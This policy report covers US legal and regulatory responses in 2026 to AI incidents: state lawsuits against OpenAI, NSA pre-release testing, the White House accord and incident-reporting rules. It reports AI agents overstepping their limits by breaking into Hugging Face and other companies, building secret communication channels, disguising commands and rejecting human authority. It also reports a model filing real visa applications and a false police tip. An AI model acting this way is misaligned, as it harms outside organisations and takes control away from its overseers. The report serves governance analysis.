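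| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Step | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | Lawsuit | ChatGPT's safety claims and harm to users |
| 3 August | 15 attorneys general | Letter | Hugging Face break-in |
| 24 August | Alabama | Subpoena | Hugging Face break-in |
| About 1 October | California | Subpoena | Hugging Face break-in |
| 14 October | Eight states | Separate lawsuits | ChatGPT's safety claims and harm to users, especially children |
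| 16 November | California | Lawsuit | OpenAI's testing and its agents' break-ins |

The October suits mainly allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable, that this led it to encourage delusions, self-harm and violence, and that the company still told the public it was safe. Each state filed in its own courts under its own laws, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another over the same advertisement. Arizona relies on its Consumer Fraud Act, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Nebraska also cites a law on the design of online services for children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

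Kansas also cites the escapes. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach on agents that accessed the internet without permission, hacked other companies and developed secret ways of communicating. He adds that models wrote themselves instructions saying they no longer answered to "corporations or governments". These incidents did not injure children using ChatGPT in Kansas, so the state probably cites them to support its broader claim that OpenAI misled the public by presenting itself as a careful company.

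The states suing OpenAI have made an unusual request that courts bar it from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). There is no accepted way to show that a model is aligned, so such an order would come close to a ban, and a single state judge would be setting the rule for a company with customers everywhere. Courts seem much more likely to grant the states' ordinary requests for civil penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young people who were harmed, and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users.

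### California's case

California's suit is the one that deals directly with control incidents. In 2025, before the break-ins, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's restructuring in return for binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, as Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports, citing Politico. By early September 2026 he was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and his office sued in San Francisco on 16 November.

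IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The first alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowing its agents into other organisations' systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That makes the Hugging Face incident look much less like isolated bad luck, though it does not mean that there were 80 cyberattacks.

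The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine covering conduct that harms a whole community, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. The victims do not have to be consumers, so it suits break-ins better than section 5 does. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. Courts have disagreed about how far the doctrine extends to modern business. Manufacturers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to end California's lead-paint case, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance judgment over opioids in 2021. OpenAI can also point out that a nuisance must affect a considerable number of people, and that its agents did little lasting damage.

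California wants an injunction, the return of any money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents against the two OpenAI entities named so far, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for the company. The court could instead count the people who saw a misleading statement. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

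The FTC has less power to obtain money in a first case. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that it cannot recover consumers' losses through its usual route to federal court, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5. It normally obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, that sets conditions on how the company operates. Breaking the order is expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. An order requiring OpenAI to contain its tests properly could therefore matter more than any penalty California is likely to collect for the incidents themselves.

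An injunction in California could have a similar effect, and may come sooner if the FTC's investigation is slow. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the state's law or created a nuisance, as the suit alleges. When OpenAI received the October subpoena, it said it had strengthened the safeguards on its research systems and notified the organisations affected. If that is true, its lawyers can argue that a judge has little left to order.

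## How do security agencies test models before release?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a process for security agencies to test a model's hacking ability before release if the developer agrees. The clearest confirmed test since officials worked out the details was of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

### One model's route to release

OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in early August because it had rated the model as its first with "critical" hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

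In section 3 of the order, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark to test how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold. The NSA's director decides whether a model passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cyber policy) and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

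Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports an objection from Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank. He said that developers can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the label. That is true of a model already on sale, because the NSA can use it like any other customer. To test an unreleased model, the agency still needs the developer to provide it.

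If a model qualifies, its developer may offer the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public release may come much later than this limited one. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that Astra went first to businesses, on 3 September, so that they could address weaknesses.

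Trump's order leaves officials to settle with developers what agencies may do with a model during those 30 days. It calls for the terms to also cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

If the test results alarm officials, section 3 gives them no power to stop the release. It rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that clause limits only section 3, and section 5 leaves officials' other legal powers intact, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. Officials can ask a developer for changes or a delay, and the developer knows they might use those powers if it refuses.

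Sam Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the government had reviewed Astra. He called the process "productive" and noted that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He did not describe any resulting changes.

### From ninety days to thirty

In the spring of 2026, intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department both wanted to test models before release. Leaked plans favoured the intelligence agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). Some Democrats also supported the intelligence agencies. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, Defense One (2026) reported. The NSA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos by then.

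Trump abandoned the planned signing on 21 May (Tech Jack Solutions, *No Gate, Just Sharing*, 2026) after lobbying by technology executives. The order he signed twelve days later cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. David Sacks called this a "game changer" because AI companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

Accounts differ on whether the abandoned draft made testing mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90 days of testing as mandatory, while Breaking Defense mentions only that the period was longer. Sacks's reaction suggests that testing was voluntary in the draft too. If Trump had dropped a compulsory test, Sacks would probably have celebrated that rather than the shorter testing period.

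Testers can run a prepared set of hacking tasks in the shorter 30-day period, but they have less time to look for abilities that nobody thought to test for.

### CAISI's older agreements

CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, was examining unreleased models well before the order. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026).

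Developers also give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and the newer agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Testing a model without its usual refusals gives officials a better idea of what it could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights.

These agreements are separate from the June order, which gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role. They also cover more than hacking. One of CAISI's partners, the data company Scale AI, has released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help with either legitimate work or weapons. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as one that might be dangerous,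 according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

CAISI has lost standing since the order. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. Budd argued in his *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that the centre's published work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. By November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The White House had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

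### The August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. On 4 August they went over it at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not publish it. Public knowledge of the terms comes mainly from people briefed on the meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Companies would keep detailed logs of who used a model during the review, and the model would stay in a high-security environment. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

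Axios also reported that employees "would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, a review would also restrict a company's internal use of the model, which outside rules rarely regulate.

The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national-security risks, but apparently does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open-weight models. On the day officials told companies this, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. He also argued that any regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials finished it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted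 worldwide* (2026).

Excluding open-weight models is odd from a security point of view, because testing before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said that a voluntary American scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The government can test those once they are public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. But Hoefer's answer does not explain why American open-weight developers should be exempt. The next day, Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering extending the scheme to open models.

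Some open-weight developers would rather be included. They fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

The NSA wants broader access than the framework covers. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that access could mean using a company's service, running a copy on government computers or getting a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model through the new programme.

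### Did testing change any releases?

The government had early access to several important models in 2026, though most of these cases came before the framework was ready.

| Model | Government's role before general release | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The NSA and CAISI had access | Anthropic had already decided to restrict it |
| Fable 5, June | Helped Anthropic test its safeguards for weeks | The Commerce Department forced it off the market three days after launch |
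| GPT-5.6, June and July | Previewed it and asked for a limited release | About two weeks with approved customers only |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, July | Google gave early access | No known change |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Reviewed it | OpenAI slowed and staged the release, citing hacking ability |

A government may restrict a model even after a successful review, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic had spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks. The American government then restricted the model over a much narrower technique. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government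 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not check its account. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June. According to Paubox, Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 returned with new guardrails and new classifiers (programs that screen for misuse). The government's intervention therefore changed the product only after its launch.

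GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case of a change before general release. On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still off the market, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the new model to government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI agreed. According to teiss, Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

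OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported, and he praised the government's technical ability. The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in another Axios article on GPT-5.6, *Scoop* (2026). That was legally correct, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model. OpenAI had also just seen his department act against a competitor.

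There may have been more interventions. In December, VandeHei wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased ones. He named no models and gave no dates, so he may have been counting Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, in which case there were fewer additional interventions than his report suggests. If he meant others, officials have been running a system much closer to licensing than the order allows.

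### Should the tests stay secret?

Testers have good reasons to keep their questions and detailed results secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and the scores would be a poor measure of how well the models handle unfamiliar tasks. Scale does not publish DualChem's questions for this reason. The NSA's hacking tasks may also reflect methods its staff use against foreign networks, and publishing them could show other governments what to defend against. Attackers would learn from detailed results which model is most worth stealing.

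Semafor's technology columnist thinks the framework's main use is to give the government a head start in attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. But he also says that nobody uses secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety, and that using them to test AI models does not inspire confidence.

Critics of the secrecy come from several political camps. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public view. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, objects to a "de facto licensing regime" that he expects to be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration produced. Neither Trahan nor Thierer can tell from outside how much oversight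 there is.

The reasons for hiding test questions do not apply to the rest of the framework. Publishing the definition of "national security risk" or the steps of a review would help a hacker very little. Yet CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose even who took part. That makes it impossible to check whether officials treat competing developers alike.

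Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review. Export controls on computer chips already use public measures of this kind. A threshold based on computing power alone would miss small, specialised models, but it would still be better than having companies guess.

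### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA protects military and intelligence networks and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both jobs. According to a New York Times report that Defense One cites, the agency has tried Mythos on the defences of American military networks and evaluated how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

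When a test turns up a flaw in widely used software, the NSA can tell the manufacturer, which protects everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying. Keeping quiet can do serious harm, as it did in 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had secretly exploited for years before someone stole its hacking tool. Officials have a procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose, but it was not designed for models that find thousands. The June order somewhat favours disclosure by giving the NSA a part in the new clearinghouse for software flaws.

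In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. The Financial Times, as summarised in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, described a request to confine the research to small teams working closely with the NSA.

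An agency that reads foreign communications could gain a great deal if few others knew of such a weakness. In early December, however, the NSA publicly urged operators of national-security systems to upgrade their encryption, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. It issued the warning sooner than the companies had expected. This counts in the agency's favour, although outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld anything.

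The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a different problem: the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers, because their contracts restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

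Such assessors could catch technical errors, but they would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. Their reports might also stay classified.

The paper's other proposal, which is easier to carry out, is for NIST, CAISI's parent institute, to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. At present, a hospital or software company cannot tell why a competitor got a powerful model first. Allies are uncertain too, as the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American review was over, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

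### What a hacking test misses

The order's benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could fall below the threshold. The government would then have to rely on CAISI or the developer to notice the danger.

Tests of a model's ability also reveal little about how it will behave. Two models may be equally good at breaking into a computer, but only one may do it without being told to. To detect this difference, testers have to watch what an agent does over many steps. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

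Timing is another weakness. Officials want to test models that are nearly ready for release, but a model can do harm months earlier, while its developer is still training and testing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on research models that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a review tied to a release date would not have covered them.

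## How must companies report incidents, and to whom?

No general federal law requires an AI company to tell the government when one of its agents gets out of control. In October 2026 the White House began demanding such reports anyway, and it based the demand partly on an agreement the companies had signed ten days earlier.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign it.

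The accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes. Each company agrees to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. An independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The monitoring covers training as well as release, so it would have applied to the research models that broke into Hugging Face.

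The board committee could matter at a company where warnings don't reach the board. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. Under the accord, an auditor could take such a warning directly to the board. But none of the four layers requires a company to show the findings to anyone outside it.

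Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

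The signatories did not agree on dates until 3 December, when they met administration officials. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they settled on two:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance.

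This schedule is tight for a serious audit. Anthropic's agreement with METR over its own incidents runs for at least eight weeks, and an auditor hired at the end of December would have one month before the board met. The December dates also concern oversight inside the companies, not when a company must tell the government that something has gone wrong.

### The Super Intelligence Force

That job went to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who heads the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth as members, with Sacks and former secretary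 of state Condoleezza Rice taking part from outside government.

*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that CISA was missing when Trump announced the project. The omission is strange because Congress has chosen CISA to collect reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days it has to make recommendations from that date, which would make them due around 12 February 2027. The recommendations are to cover security risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation. The members also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects.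 According to the White House, they did not discuss any new laws or rules.

Michael is building the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On 12 November he told the task force about progress on national reporting standards. A drawback of putting a Pentagon official in charge is that a company may hesitate to report its failures to the Pentagon during a dispute with it. The Pentagon buys the companies' models and has already fought with Anthropic over usage terms.

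### "Not optional"

On 9 October, before the system existed, Anthropic told the task force about several incidents, including the visa applications that its model had submitted to the State Department. The task force's leaders replied with a public statement to the whole industry, in which they said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm and cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they added. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, print the whole statement and note that it did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident.

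The statement cites no statute. It refers to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading AI companies, apparently meaning the accord. But none of the accord's four layers includes a promise to notify the government, and companies that never signed it made no promises under it.

Officials have since talked about mandatory reporting as something they might introduce. The charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches and hacks. In an interview on 17 October, Clayton also described mandatory reporting as an idea under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Officials would have little reason to study whether to create a legal duty that already existed, so "not optional" is best understood as a demand.

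A president may be able to require reporting without Congress. In January 2024 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make some developers report safety-test results to the Commerce Department (Axios, *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*, 2024). Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation, and Trump later revoked the order behind the requirement. His task force did not invoke the act in October.

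Even without a statute, ignoring the task force would be risky for a company because officials could cancel its federal contracts or restrict its models, as they did Anthropic's Fable 5. Kupor said the task force would work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. This pressure works only if officials already know about an incident or seem likely to discover it.

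### Reporting duties in law

The main federal reporting law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It requires companies in critical sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty depends on a detailed rule from CISA, which proposed a version in 2024 and later moved its target date for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

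Congress wrote this law to make victims report attacks. If it had applied to the July break-in, Hugging Face might have had to report an attack on its servers. OpenAI might have had to report that the agents had taken over part of its own research network, but not that they had attacked another company. The SEC's 2023 disclosure rule is similarly limited to cyber incidents that affect a company's own systems or data. It requires publicly traded companies to disclose such an incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors.

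California and New York have laws written for AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report.

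| Source of the request or duty | What a company should report | Recipient | Time limit | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House statement, October 2026 | Any incident involving its models | Government, those affected and the public | Immediately | No statute cited |
| Guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Control incidents and near-misses | CAISI and the NSA | None fixed | Voluntary |
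| Federal act of 2022 | Substantial cyber incident at the company itself | CISA | 72 hours | Depends on CISA's final rule |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Civil penalties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |

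Most of the incidents of 2026 would probably fall outside California's definition, including the one at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt. The definition covers loss of control of a model if someone dies or is injured, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Another part of the definition may apply. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, but lawyers could dispute whether this increased the risk of a catastrophe. The public might not hear about a report, because California exempts these reports from its public-records law. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised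 summary each year.

The future of the state laws is uncertain. The Justice Department's new AI task force has taken over its predecessor's job of challenging state AI laws in court. In Congress, a Senate bill would make the Pentagon's large AI suppliers report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. The bill would give the government a firm legal basis to demand reports from its main suppliers, but not from companies that sell only to the public.

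### The October guidance

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. The guidance gives officials and companies a common definition of a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from an ordinary cyber incident, in which a computer system is the target. An event can be both, as the Hugging Face break-in was. A control incident can also involve no hacking, for example if an agent makes a payment or contacts an outsider without permission.

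An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. If a criminal hides an instruction in a web page and the agent obeys it, that is not a control incident. The visa applications fit the definition fairly well. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model had to fill in a practice copy of the form, and when the copy failed to load, it found the real one. The false murder tip is less clear, because Anthropic's instructions were so loose that a lawyer could argue the model did roughly what it was told.

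The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The message board that agents built at OpenAI in May, two months before the break-in, was at least a near-miss.

The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Companies should limit what agents can reach, watch for activity outside those limits, and be able to shut the agents down. They should keep the evidence an investigation would need, and check that their controls work before restarting. Senior leaders should approve each start or restart. Requiring their approval might have changed OpenAI's decision to resume hacking tests on 7 July.

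At the reporting stage, a company should meet its legal duties, including any to CISA. The agencies then ask it to share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, and to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record. Hospitals and rival developers can use public reports for this purpose, but not a confidential file at the NSA.

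### Why a company might stay silent

In a single statement, the White House told companies to report incidents and to cooperate with law enforcement. A company's lawyers will notice that its incident reports could become evidence for law enforcement.

The legal risk of reporting is greatest for near-misses. If managers report in June that their agents keep escaping, and the agents break into another company in July, the June report helps a prosecutor argue that the managers knew what would happen. A company that says nothing about the early escapes leaves less evidence. So lawyers have the most reason to discourage the reports that could do the most to prevent a break-in.

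A company's admissions can be used against it in court. California's civil complaint, for example, cites OpenAI's own count of how often it lost control of its agents. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that companies will hesitate to join Gold Eagle, a government programme for sharing newly discovered software flaws, if what they share exposes them to lawsuits, antitrust claims or bad publicity. As a precedent for protecting them, it points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, in which Congress shielded companies from liability for sharing information about threats. That law is due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

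However, a company that could cancel its liability simply by reporting an incident would have less reason to pay for a secure sandbox, and its victims could lose their claim to compensation. Fear of the law has not stopped every disclosure. Anthropic reported the visa applications while the FTC was investigating the company, although many of the earlier disclosures came late.

The 2022 act protects a company's report but leaves the company answerable for its conduct. Regulators may not base an enforcement action on information they obtained solely from a required report, and a court may not admit the report as evidence. Regulators can still investigate the incident and punish the company using other evidence. This approach seems better for AI than full immunity, because officials quickly learn what happened and the company still has a reason to be careful.

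The Super Intelligence Force discussed legal relief at its meeting on 12 November, but accounts differ on who would benefit. A Bloomberg report, carried by Egypt's Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, says officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Bloomberg saw this as a shift from threats to incentives. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies when an AI-assisted attack has overwhelmed their defences. A Reuters report carried by CNA likewise describes critical infrastructure providers coming forward without fear of legal consequences.

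Two of the three accounts therefore describe help for victims, which is much easier to justify. A bank that reports an intrusion has not put anyone else in danger, and its report may expose a developer that has kept quiet. Relief for developers would be a larger concession and would be hard to reconcile with Clayton's comment in October about AI products that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

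### How aviation handled the same conflict

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

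The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

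NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA sends reports of accidents to the independent investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department.

A pilot also gets some protection if the FAA learns of a violation in another way. The agency can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

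- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.
- The violation was inadvertent, not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

Similar conditions would distinguish sensibly between the AI incidents of 2026. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face incident a day after finding the stolen credentials, though officials could argue that it should have known sooner. OpenAI would probably have missed the deadline for the Australian breach. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it, so it would just have met the deadline. A developer that lost control of its agents dozens of times would soon stop qualifying for leniency.

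The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to an accident than to a near-miss, and aviation's rules would not have protected the report. The warnings before it are better candidates for protected reporting. If OpenAI had been able to report the May message board with that protection, other developers might have checked whether their own agents were communicating the same way, much as TWA's pilots could have used United's warning.

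The comparison is also weaker because NASA protects individuals, whereas the White House wants reports from companies. The FAA has a separate arrangement for airlines and usually forgoes a fine if the airline promptly discloses an inadvertent violation and fixes the cause. This is a closer model for an AI developer, but the airline is not anonymous to its regulator.

Reports from AI companies would be hard to keep anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of the model or the test could identify the developer. A report might also reveal trade secrets, or a weakness that hackers could exploit before the company fixed it.

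There is also no obvious equivalent of NASA. Ferguson helps lead the task force asking for reports, and his agency, the FTC, is investigating two of the companies that would send them. The Justice Department's task force works with the same body. CAISI cannot punish anyone, but its parent department, Commerce, restricted Anthropic's models in June. The NSA may want to use a reported software flaw for spying. To copy the aviation system, Congress would have to give some agency enough staff to analyse the reports and forbid it from passing them to investigators, except in defined cases.

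Congress would also have to make any promise of leniency binding on the states. The FAA's promise of leniency is valuable to pilots because the agency largely controls whether they keep their licences. A similar promise from Clayton would not stop California's attorney general from taking action, or a private company from suing over damage an AI agent did to its network.

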